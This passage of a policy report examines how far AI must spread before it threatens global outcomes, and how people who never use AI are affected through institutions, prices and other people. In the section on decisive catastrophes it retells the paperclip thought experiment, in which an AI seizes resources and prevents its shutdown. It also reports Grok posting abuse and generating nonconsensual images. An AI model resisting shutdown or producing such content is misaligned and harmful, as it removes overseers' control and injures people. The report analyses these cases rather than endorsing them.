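# How widely AI must be deployed to threaten global outcomes, and whether people who never use it can be protected by human control

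## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects people whether or not they use it. *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption* (Goron, 2026) reports that, by Microsoft's count, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, in the second quarter of 2026. The rest still come into contact with AI in other ways. An insurer may use a model to estimate how risky a customer is, and an agency may use one to estimate whether a child is likely to suffer mistreatment, even if the customer and the family have never used a chatbot. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 such uses, which they discuss in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

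This report asks how widely AI must spread before it can change outcomes for the whole world, and whether human control can protect people who never use it. The answer depends on how much AI there is, whom it affects, and who controls it, which can vary independently. A few dozen engineers could run a system that balances a continent's power supply, while millions of people could use a chatbot for recipes with hardly any effect on others.

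### Kinds of AI system

A predictive model takes facts about a person and returns a score, such as the chance that they will commit a crime or fall ill. A judge, doctor or company then acts on the score. Many of these models use machine learning, in which a program works out its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Most of the tools that Narayanan and Kapoor listed use decades-old statistical methods and a small set of hand-picked variables, and they found none that used the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The software that most affects a non-user's life may therefore be far less advanced than the newest AI.

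More complex models can go wrong in ways that are harder to spot. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the model had partly inferred the diagnosis from the treatment. The patients were non-users in the ordinary sense, because they did not choose the model and probably few knew of it.

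Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products each person sees, and in what order. They can affect someone who has no account, because they influence what that person's relatives, colleagues and fellow voters read.

Generative models produce new text, images, sound or computer code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the leading models as general-purpose, meaning that they can do many kinds of task. This breadth makes them useful but also hard to limit to harmless uses. For example, a model that can write working software can also help to write malicious software.

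An AI agent acts with limited human oversight, for instance by running programs or operating a computer. Most current agents are built around a generative model. Bengio and colleagues consider failures by agents more dangerous than failures by systems that only give answers, because a person has less chance to step in before the damage occurs. An agent's mistake can directly cancel a non-user's order or close their account, whereas a person who gets bad advice from a chatbot might ignore it.

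### Developing, deploying, adopting

Developing an AI system means building and training it. Deploying it means putting it to use, which a company can do internally without offering it to anyone else. Adoption is one person's or organisation's decision to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption grows, and it may require new habits, new kinds of firm and new laws.

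Narayanan and Kapoor also separate invention (a new method) from innovation (a product that uses it). A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law: somebody creates a new language model, somebody else builds a legal research tool on it, and diffusion happens only when large numbers of law firms adopt the tool.

Each step happens at its own speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades, and their main precedent is electricity. Productivity statistics showed little benefit for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained much from electric motors only after they had redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed people. Where mistakes can do serious harm, as in medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns and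 regulation to slow diffusion further. They also think the risks of AI, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment rather than development. On that view, slow diffusion gives society time to notice and fix problems.

The argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. Deployment differs from diffusion because a single organisation can deploy a powerful system even if no one else has adopted AI. Some dangers can also arise before deployment. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) points out that a developer could accidentally leak a model or have it stolen. How quickly ordinary firms change their workflows has little bearing on either risk.

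### What counts as a global outcome

A global outcome is one that affects most of humanity or its long-term prospects, such as a pandemic, a war between great powers, a worldwide financial collapse or a lasting loss of human influence over events. Most harm from AI is much smaller in scale. The sepsis model's failures were grave for the patients concerned but confined to the hospitals that ran it.

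Systemic risk is broader than local harm, but definitions differ on how much broader. In finance, which used the term earlier, it means the risk that an entire system collapses because its parts are connected and failures spread between them. An electricity grid can fail in the same way when the loss of one power station sets off the loss of others. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, gave the term a new meaning. It covers risks from the most capable general-purpose models, where these have a large effect on the EU market through their reach, or harm public health, safety, rights or society in ways that can spread at scale. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) adopt the EU wording in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, but note how far it departs from the financial definition. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks in a third way, as those that result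 from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy.

Of these meanings, the financial one is the most useful here because it concerns how harm spreads, and leaves open both how common AI is and how large the damage will be. If a risk counts as systemic only when it results from widespread deployment, nobody can use the concept to find out how much deployment is needed, because the answer is already in the definition. The EU's meaning includes disasters that are not global. One example in an explanatory passage of the Act is an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city.

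Catastrophic and existential risks are at the top of the scale. Hendrycks and colleagues describe catastrophes as events with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and call them existential when humanity could not recover. Extinction would be existential, and so would a permanent dystopia. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global outcome and a catastrophe, but it would not be existential if societies rebuilt afterwards.

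### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

People usually picture an AI catastrophe as a single event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes another, the accumulative hypothesis.

A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and has one overwhelming cause. The standard illustration is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone gives a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, the system acquires computing power, then factories and energy, and stops people from switching it off. Each gain makes the next one easier, and no rival force exists to stop the system. The scenario doesn't depend on malice in the machine or on any particular number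 of users.

In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions build up and interact. Each looks manageable, but together they wear down society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and recover, until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have ruined public debate, and household devices give criminals a way into national networks. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. A more resilient world might have survived the blackout, but in this one already unstable markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust what they hear, so governments cannot restore order or coordinate with one another, and regional conflicts grow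 into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh stipulates the conditions in this scenario and does not estimate how likely they are. She answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and cites the way COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can travel fast, but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small interacting effects. She accepts that the complexity is real and says researchers should therefore build simulations and look for early signs of instability. That is a reasonable programme, but most of the work remains to be done.

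The wider literature offers some support for the accumulative picture. Uuk and colleagues screened 1,781 documents, selected 86, and concluded that systemic risks from AI tend to be cumulative and seldom have a single source. But they catalogued what academics had written without judging how plausible it was, and Kasirzadeh was one of the co-authors.

The two hypotheses suggest different answers about how widely AI must be deployed. On the decisive path, one system may be enough. It would need widespread network connections to reach factories, power grids and markets, but those can exist whether or not the public has taken up AI. The accumulative path starts from a world in which AI is already part of almost every aspect of daily life, and the harms come from many systems in many places, so wider deployment plausibly means more danger. How much more is unknown. Kasirzadeh refers to critical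 thresholds but leaves their values to other research.

A danger can grow gradually while only a few actors control it, so the distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" does not fully match the one between a few actors and everybody. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who contrasts nuclear weapons, which a handful of powerful actors control, with climate change, which adds up from the choices of everyone in the world. Yet she also counts the steady build-up of nuclear arsenals as accumulation.

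### Control of systems, not of people

In this question, control means people's ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system, not the use of AI to control a population. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens may have excellent control of the system, even though the citizens have none.

Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Non-users can be harmed long before that point, because whoever controls a system may not be acting on their behalf. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool "we can and should remain in control of", but whether that control protects non-users depends largely on who "we" are. They expect control to rest mainly with people and organisations, which eases the worry about runaway machines but leaves open whether an organisation will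 use its control for the good of outsiders.

The kind of catastrophe also affects who could exercise control on everyone's behalf. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced development and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. She recommends using both because a central inspector of advanced models could easily miss a slow decline spread across banks, courts and newspapers.

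### Why there may be no single threshold

There may be no single share of the population that must use AI before the world is at risk. One reason is that, according to the same explanatory passage of the AI Act, systemic risks increase with both a model's capabilities and its reach. If that is right, either can partly make up for the other. A very capable model with few users might pose as much risk as a weaker one with many, so any threshold for reach would fall as models improved.

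How widely AI must be deployed, and in what sense, depends on the route to a global outcome. If a developer or an army runs a powerful enough system with access to critical infrastructure, nobody else has to use AI. The risk of deliberate misuse depends on how many people have access. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that when many people can obtain a dangerous technology, one of them is enough to cause devastation, and that the least cautious research group may decide for everyone by publishing a model that others would have withheld.

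Correlated failure, in which many systems fail together from a shared cause, depends on how many institutions rely on the same AI, even if their customers never use it. Changes in opinion or behaviour may have a tipping point, a share of the population beyond which the change spreads on its own. Gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, depends on how much human participation AI has replaced.

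These quantities can change independently. Public use of chatbots could stall at about a fifth of working-age people while more banks came to depend on one supplier's model, and the adoption figures would not show the change.

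## How pervasive AI is and how to measure it

Most published figures on the spread of AI count users. User counts are easy to compare between countries, but they leave out what people do with AI and how much depends on it. There are at least five things to measure:

- reach: the share of people who use AI
- intensity: how much they use it, in hours or as a share of working time
- decision share: the proportion of consequential decisions that AI makes or shapes, meaning decisions that seriously affect someone's money, health, liberty or safety
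- critical positions: how many of the posts on which much else depends, such as the control room of a power grid, AI holds
- unreviewed authority: how much AI can do before a person checks it

### Two invented countries

Imagine two countries with 10 million adults each. In Cookland, 60% of adults ask a chatbot for recipes, for about ten minutes a week, and no institution uses AI. In Gridland, only 2% of adults use AI, for about two hours a week, all in their jobs at the grid operator, the banks and the benefits agency. There, AI balances the electricity supply, grants or refuses loans, and decides who receives benefits. Staff look at a refusal only if the applicant appeals.

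| Measure | Cookland | Gridland |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 60% of adults | 2% of adults |
| Intensity, per user | 10 minutes a week | 2 hours a week |
| Intensity, averaged over all adults | 6 minutes a week | 2.4 minutes a week |
| Decision share | Close to zero | Nearly all loans and benefit claims |
| Critical positions | None | Grid, credit and benefits |
| Unreviewed authority | None | Everything except appeals |

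AI is 30 times as pervasive in Cookland as in Gridland when measured by reach, but far more pervasive in Gridland when measured by decision share, critical positions or unreviewed authority. Either country can rank higher on intensity, depending on whether one divides the hours of use among users or among all adults. If a faulty update reached both countries, some people in Cookland would have a bad dinner. Gridland could have a blackout and thousands of missed benefit payments, and most of the people affected there would never have used AI.

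The measures on which Gridland scores higher can also give different results from one another. If AI decided every parking fine in a country, it would make many decisions without holding a critical position. If Gridland's benefits agency hired clerks to check every refusal, AI would shape as many decisions as before but have less unreviewed authority.

The number of people who can use a model still matters for some dangers. Six million people in Cookland have access to a model that may be able to do much more than suggest recipes, and a few of them might misuse it.

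### How many people use AI

Microsoft estimates every quarter how many people use generative AI across most of the world. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. The rate was 27.5% in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 15.4% in the Global South. In the second quarter, the rates rose to 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The North's lead is growing, but about two thirds of users live in the South because the North has only about a fifth of the world's working-age people.

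Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft makes the estimate. They start with data that Windows computers send to the company, which show whether someone has visited an AI site such as ChatGPT or Gemini. They then scale the result up to the whole population:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × an adjustment for phones

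Each step adds some error. In parts of Europe, most Windows users refuse to share their data, so the researchers blend each country's own figure with the world average. Where people agree to share at half the average rate, the two figures get equal weight, so if 40% of the observed Windows users used AI and the world average was 20%, the estimate would use 30%. Blending keeps small samples from producing extreme results, but it makes countries look more alike than they are.

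The adjustment for phones may distort the total more. Misra and colleagues assume that people who use AI on a computer are no more or less likely than others to use it on a phone. If 10% of people use AI on each device, this assumption implies that 1% use it on both, for a total of 19%. But someone who uses a chatbot at work is surely more likely than average to use one on their phone. If half the computer users also used AI on a phone, the total would be 15%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption probably inflates the estimate, though they expect the effect to be slight.

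Other omissions make the figure too low. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the measure covers only certain websites and apps, not AI features inside other software such as office programs and business systems. Microsoft also has little data from Russia, Iran and parts of China. Forsal.pl's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* reports that official Chinese statistics put the country's adoption well above Microsoft's 16.4%. The same article describes a more basic criticism, that the method counts a single visit the same as daily use.

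Estimates of AI use differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, while Microsoft's estimate for the United States in early 2026 is 31.3%. Use is unlikely to have fallen, so most of the difference probably comes from how each estimate was made.

Estimates of AI use vary even more among workers. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports that 12% of workers in 35 European countries used generative AI at work in 2024. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), 74% of the public-sector workers surveyed in the EU used some form of AI. The difference between these figures is not a measure of growth, because the second survey covered one sector, asked about more kinds of AI, and used a sample recruited online that does not represent the workforce.

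Bengio and colleagues use the stricter definition of weekly use and count at least 700 million people, based on evidence from before December 2025. They report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the rate is probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Their country rates rely largely on Microsoft's data, so they do not independently confirm Microsoft's estimates.

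Low AI use in poorer countries often reflects a lack of internet access more than a lack of interest. Misra and colleagues estimate that 12% of working-age people in Zambia use AI, compared with 34% of those who are online. In Pakistan the figures are 10% and 33%. AI use in such countries could therefore rise quickly as more people get online.

### What share of decisions AI makes

No country or sector seems to have a public figure for the share of consequential decisions that AI makes or shapes. The available evidence is about AI users, and it is more detailed for government and health than for finance.

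In the public-sector survey, 91% of respondents in South Africa used AI, as did 74% in the EU and the United States and 61% in the United Kingdom. Far more used generative AI than decision-support AI, which helps officials choose between options. This suggests that AI's formal role in decisions is much smaller than the overall rates imply. But a caseworker who asks a chatbot whether a claim looks suspicious is also using AI to make a decision, and the survey would count this as generative AI. Supervisors used AI more than other staff (84% against 68%), so AI may be reaching the people with the most authority, though the figures don't show what they used it for.

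*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The 76% would include both doctors who consulted the chatbot once and doctors who consult it about every patient. The figure also doesn't measure how often the chatbot changed the treatment.

Finance has a longer history of automation, but most of the evidence comes from incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices to which automated high-speed trading probably contributed. The crash shows that programs were already important in the market, but not what proportion of trades, loans or insurance decisions depends on AI today.

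To measure the decision share properly, an agency or a bank would have to record how many decisions it made, how often staff had seen an AI output before deciding, and how often that output changed the result. The last number is the hardest to obtain because it requires comparing the result with what people would have decided without AI. Critical positions are easier to count in principle, since a country has a limited number of grid operators and payment systems, but no figure comparable to Microsoft's exists for them or for the authority that organisations delegate to AI without review.

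### Whether high-stakes uses will spread slowly

Without direct data, people have to judge the later measures from arguments about how technology spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect high-stakes uses to take decades, based partly on a comparison with electricity and an account of how organisations learn.

Where mistakes can be serious, safety limits how much developers can let people use a system, even though they need real use to improve it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because every test put people at risk. Regulators, such as the US Food and Drug Administration for medical devices, add further delay. Governments can also respond when new dangers appear. After the Flash Crash, for example, new rules introduced circuit breakers,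 which pause trading when prices move too sharply.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that ordinary uses also spread more slowly than headlines suggest. A company can release a product to everyone in a day, but people still have to change how they work. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so each one may have to learn separately where AI helps. The study that found 40% of American adults using generative AI in August 2024 also found that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, though the range is wide and the data are old. Generative AI's 40% adoption within two years also looks faster than the personal computer's 20% in three. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this comparison because a computer was expensive and its owner might use it for hours, whereas trying a chatbot costs almost nothing.

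The AI Futures Project replies that the argument is based on the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. For example, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an untested update in 2025. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions once it was back.

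Second, the essay argues that people can use a general-purpose chatbot without their institution deciding to adopt it. To use a sepsis predictor, a hospital had to buy it, connect it to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can open ChatGPT between patients, perhaps against the hospital's rules. The essay cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

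The essay also rejects hours as a measure of importance. An official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session, and the essay notes press reports that the Trump administration may have done so in 2025, which the government denied. The adopters who matter most to the AI Futures Project are AI companies, governments and the armed forces. If those three adopt AI quickly, slow adoption by other institutions makes little difference.

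Evidence from 2026 supports the AI Futures Project most clearly in software. Microsoft counted pull requests (proposals to change a shared program) associated with AI agents on GitHub, its site for storing and sharing code. The monthly number rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, about 28 times as many. All code uploads to the site rose by 78% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest, which is now out of date. Microsoft sells such tools, so it has an interest in showing that their use is growing, and more uploads don't necessarily mean better software. But such a large change in ten months is hard to reconcile with a general rule that diffusion takes decades.

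Software is a favourable case for AI adoption, because programmers can test code easily and seldom need a regulator's permission. Adoption there may still affect other sectors. Banks and grid operators rely on software, so code written by AI can enter a critical system before anyone there decides to let AI run it. The number of software developers in the United States grew by 8.5% in 2025, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will mostly assist workers.

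The public-sector survey partly supports both views. Decision-support AI is still much less widely used than generative AI, as one would expect if institutions adopt formal decision systems cautiously. But general-purpose tools have spread among officials anyway, as the AI Futures Project predicted. Worldwide use is growing at a pace between those the two views suggest. The share of working-age people who use AI rose by one percentage point between the first and second quarters of 2026, and at that rate it would reach half in about eight years.

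For global outcomes, the point about aggressive adopters is the stronger one. A slow average gives little protection if a single army or power company moves fast, and Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on hospitals and courts doesn't rule that out. But the AI Futures Project's statistics count lawyers, doctors and officials who use AI, which shows that people in important jobs consult it, but not how much authority they have given it. Most of the essay's evidence is about how widely AI is used, while its argument depends on which decisions and positions have been handed to AI.

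### The thresholds in EU law

The European Union has had to choose numbers, because a law needs to specify whom it covers. Its two main thresholds measure different things.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with the widest reach. The threshold is an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies that run these services must assess and reduce four groups of systemic risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, damage to elections and public debate, and harm to public health and minors.

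The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it identifies those models mainly by capability. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

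Two of those criteria concern reach. One is the number of registered end users, for which the Annex sets no figure. The other is the model's impact on the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The business criterion comes closer to measuring effects on non-users, since 10,000 firms may have millions of customers who never use the model themselves. But meeting it only gives the Commission grounds to designate a model and does not automatically trigger the duties.

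These rules may change. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) report in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the compute threshold is already under scrutiny for revision. They also discuss the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in 2025. One passage would make the Commission's Digital Services Act team solely responsible for advance investigations of AI built into the largest platforms, but it would leave both numbers unchanged.

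Gridland would fall below both thresholds if its institutions used small models of their own. With only 10 million adults, it could not reach 45 million users. The AI Act covers such systems elsewhere, in a list of high-risk uses that includes credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and safety components of the electricity supply. However, those rules apply to each use separately and do not require a count of the critical positions AI holds across a country.

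### What makes a risk systemic

Hacker and colleagues think that the EU has defined systemic risk badly. From definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, they derive four criteria for judging whether a risk is systemic:

- Scale and scope: the damage affects a large part of a system.
- Collective harm: the damage goes beyond the sum of individual injuries, for example when people stop trusting the courts.
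- Irreversibility: the damage may last a long time or prove impossible to undo.
- Complexity: connections between the parts let trouble spread in ways that nobody can fully predict.

Only the first criterion depends much on how many people are affected, and none refers to how advanced the AI is. Hacker and colleagues attach no numbers to the criteria, so a regulator would still have to decide how large or lasting the damage must be.

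They also describe four levels at which such risks can arise. At the single-model level, one widely used model fails, and its errors appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. At the multi-model level, separate models fail together, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data. At the model-platform level, a social network amplifies what a model produces. Their example is Grok, which generated nonconsensual sexual images of people at scale on X. At the model-institution level, AI becomes part of government, policing or finance, as when a police force uses biased predictions to decide where to send officers.

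Cookland could suffer the first of these if all its chatbots relied on one model, although bad recipes would hardly meet the criteria. Gridland's danger is mainly at the institutional level, where the number of users matters least.

The AI Act covers only part of this range, because it requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. After considering several readings, Hacker and colleagues reluctantly conclude that this means the most advanced models must make the risk significantly greater than less advanced models do. A risk that is equally high with old and new models does not count, however serious it is. Their examples of excluded risks are "nudification", in which fairly ordinary image models turn photographs of real people into fake nudes, and repeated failures of older AI in banks. A model can also lose its classification when newer ones replace it among the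 "most advanced", even though it still does the same work for the same institutions.

They therefore object to the compute threshold, because training compute measures how much calculation went into making a model, not where people use it. A threshold of 10^25 operations can miss a small system deep inside critical infrastructure and include a huge model that hardly anyone has connected to anything. The threshold also becomes less reliable as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

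There is still a good case for a compute threshold, and Hacker and colleagues accept part of it. A single number gives companies a clear rule, spares small firms a heavy burden and lets regulators concentrate on the most likely sources of danger. A developer can also calculate compute before releasing a model, but can count users only afterwards. This matters for any danger that could arise while a model is still inside the company and has too few users to meet a reach threshold.

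Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act define systemic risk in one place and state in another which models carry the extra duties. Lawmakers could then keep a compute threshold as a practical choice about whom to regulate first, without implying that models below it are safe. This seems right and would have little downside, but it would not bring Gridland's systems under the extra duties. To do that, a regulator would have to know which positions AI holds, and nobody currently counts them.

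## Direct and indirect exposure

Counting AI users leaves out people whom AI affects only through others. Epidemiologists have long dealt with a similar problem in air pollution, because people who have never driven still breathe exhaust fumes. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from that work. Ambient exposure is the concentration of a pollutant in the air everyone shares. Personal exposure is the amount one person takes in, which also depends on where they go and what they do.

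Direct, or personal, exposure to AI is a person's own deliberate use of it, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Indirect exposure means being affected by AI that others use. It includes ambient exposure, which comes from the algorithms behind institutions and media that rank search results, score credit applications and set the order in which an emergency department sees its patients. It also includes physical contact with machines that AI controls.

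The comparison with pollution has limits. Parikh and colleagues point out that AI can improve health as well as damage it. Distance also doesn't protect people from AI. Moving to the countryside reduces exposure to exhaust, but one update to a widely used model can change what millions of people encounter, wherever they live. Distinguishing personal from ambient exposure is still useful because they call for different remedies. People can reduce their personal exposure by changing their habits, but reducing ambient exposure usually takes regulation because it depends on what institutions do.

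Non-users differ systematically from the rest of the population. In a survey of 1,163 American adults that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 73% of people without a high-school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Yet most data on AI use come from companies' own logs, which cover only users. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes.

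### How AI reaches people who do not use it

Institutions are the most familiar channel of indirect exposure. A hospital, for example, may use AI to decide who gets extra care. Parikh and colleagues cite a well-known case in which algorithms trained on past medical spending underestimated how ill Black patients were, because the health system had spent less on them than on other patients who were just as sick. Avoiding AI would not have protected those patients, nor would it protect people whom a government wrongly accuses of benefit fraud after an automated system flags them.

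AI also reaches people through friends, relatives and strangers who use it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant that serves one person can involve someone who never uses it. An assistant that reads its owner's email also reads what the owner's friends wrote, and it may infer private information about them from messages, calendars and documents. A note-taking or wearable assistant may record whoever is nearby.

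Other people's use of AI may also change non-users' relationships. In the newspaper commentary *AI will affect your social life, even if you've never used it*, Lassman draws on interviews with people in their 20s and 30s to argue that friends who confide in chatbots confide less in each other. One of Lassman's friends came home elated from a date, found his flatmates asleep and asked a chatbot to play the part of one. He also texted Lassman, who replied in time for him to talk to a person instead. Interviews cannot show how common this is, and several interviewees said that AI helped them think more clearly about their relationships.

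A third channel is the surroundings that everyone in a place shares, such as prices, information and culture. Some American landlords set rents with software that recommends a price for each flat. *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) cites a White House Council of Economic Advisers estimate that algorithmic pricing cost renters an average of $70 a month in 2023, or $3.8 billion in total. These figures correspond to about 4.5 million households, roughly a tenth of American renters, so the average presumably covers only tenants whose landlords use the software. Estimates of the effect vary, and one study found no market-wide rise in rents from a 2017 merger between two suppliers. When a landlord uses the software to raise a tenant's rent, the increase is an institution's decision, but it also affects shared surroundings if other landlords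 see rents rising nearby and raise theirs to match.

Language may be changing in a similar way. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that words ChatGPT favours have entered spontaneous speech in podcasts. In an accompanying experiment, people's spoken use of words a chatbot had introduced rose by 36 percentage points after a short text conversation with it. The experiment tested only users, but others could pick up the words from them. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a more moderate rise in unscripted speech and could not definitively attribute it to AI. Some of the words may already have been getting more popular, and we can't observe how speech would have changed over the same years without chatbots.

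Finally, AI can harm people physically. A self-driving car can hit a pedestrian, a fault in the AI software that runs a power grid can black out a town, and an army can use AI to choose whom to attack. Whether the victims use AI themselves makes little difference, and the harm may be done before anyone can object.

A non-user's options for dealing with the exposure depend partly on the channel. A patient can appeal against a hospital's decision, and a guest can ask a friend to turn off a recorder, but when rents rise across a whole city, tenants have no particular person to ask.

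### Cases near the line

Someone who scrolls through a ranked feed is exposed both directly and indirectly. They open the app on purpose and can close it, but the company decides what the ranking favours. Parikh and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their distinction, since a person who reads health posts in such a feed is both making a personal choice and receiving ambient curation. The labels work better for effects than for people. For example, losing an evening to the app is a direct effect on the scroller, while hostility from neighbours whom the same ranking has turned against the scroller's religion would be an indirect one.

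People may also use AI without knowing it, for example by arguing with a customer-service agent that is a chatbot. This counts as indirect exposure because direct exposure requires knowing use. The rule makes sense because people can only decline a tool if they know it is there. It may still seem odd, since telling someone they are typing to a chatbot would make their exposure direct without changing the software. The rule also makes exposure harder to measure, because a survey that asks people whether they use AI will record these people as non-users, even though they have had as much contact with it as some users.

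A patient whose doctor consults AI is exposed indirectly, because the doctor is the user. This is true even if the doctor explains the tool and the patient agrees to it, although agreeing gives the patient some control over the exposure. Parikh and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American doctors reported using AI in their work, so many patients who have never used a chatbot are probably in this position.

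People in a village without an internet connection can still be exposed to AI. The World Bank uses AI to estimate poverty in places with little data, and the estimates influence which areas receive help. The World Health Organization and the Global Fund, a large funder of malaria programmes, use AI models to estimate how many people have malaria or are at risk of it. If a model overestimates a poor village's wealth, the people there may lose aid and never learn why. Parikh and colleagues allow for the possibility that AI does not reach some people at all, but being offline does not guarantee that someone is unaffected.

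### When one person's use changes another's outcome

In an ordinary drug trial, one patient's pill does not change another patient's blood pressure, so researchers can compare people who took the drug with people who did not. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls this the assumption of no interference, where interference means that one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. The paper explains that this assumption usually fails for infectious diseases. A vaccinated person is less likely to catch the disease, and so less likely to pass it to an unvaccinated neighbour.

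AI can also cause interference. In a ranked feed, one person's clicks can change what the system shows their friends. Parikh and colleagues describe this as one person's personal exposure creating ambient exposure for others.

Halloran, Auranen and colleagues (2017), in *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases*, define four effects by comparing two populations, one in which some people have had a vaccine and one in which nobody has. With AI in place of the vaccine, the definitions become:

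- Direct effect: the difference between users and non-users in the population with AI.
- Indirect effect: the difference between non-users in the population with AI and people in the population without it.
- Total effect: the difference between users in the population with AI and people in the population without it.
- Overall effect: the difference between the averages for the two whole populations.

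*Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* sets out the formal version. Suppose that a share *a* of the population uses AI. Let Y(1; *a*) be the average outcome for users and Y(0; *a*) the average for non-users, where Y measures something bad, such as days of illness. Then:

direct effect = Y(0; *a*) − Y(1; *a*)

indirect effect = Y(0; 0) − Y(0; *a*)

total effect = Y(0; 0) − Y(1; *a*) = direct effect + indirect effect

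Comparing users with non-users measures only the direct effect of AI, so it can be wrong about whether AI helps or harms users overall. Suppose AI lowers everyone's pay by $100 a month but earns its users an extra $50. Users are then $50 better off than non-users, so AI seems to help them, but they are $50 worse off than if nobody had it.

We also cannot infer from the direct effect whether non-users gain or lose. Halloran and colleagues give the example of bednets against malaria. A net protects whoever sleeps under it, but the mosquitoes may then bite people without nets more often. A net treated with insecticide also protects the neighbours, because it kills mosquitoes that would have bitten them.

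### A routing app on two roads

Suppose 1,000 drivers commute into a town every morning. The main road takes 10 + *x*/50 minutes when *x* cars use it, and a side street takes 20 + *y*/20 minutes when *y* cars use it. Without an app, everybody takes the main road, which takes 10 + 1,000/50 = 30 minutes. Some drivers then get a routing app that sends them down the side street whenever it is faster.

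Each car that moves from the main road to the side street makes the main road slightly quicker and the side street slightly slower. Once *y* cars have moved, the main road takes 30 − *y*/50 minutes and the side street takes 20 + *y*/20. The two times are equal when *y* ≈ 143, and the journey then takes about 27.1 minutes on either road.

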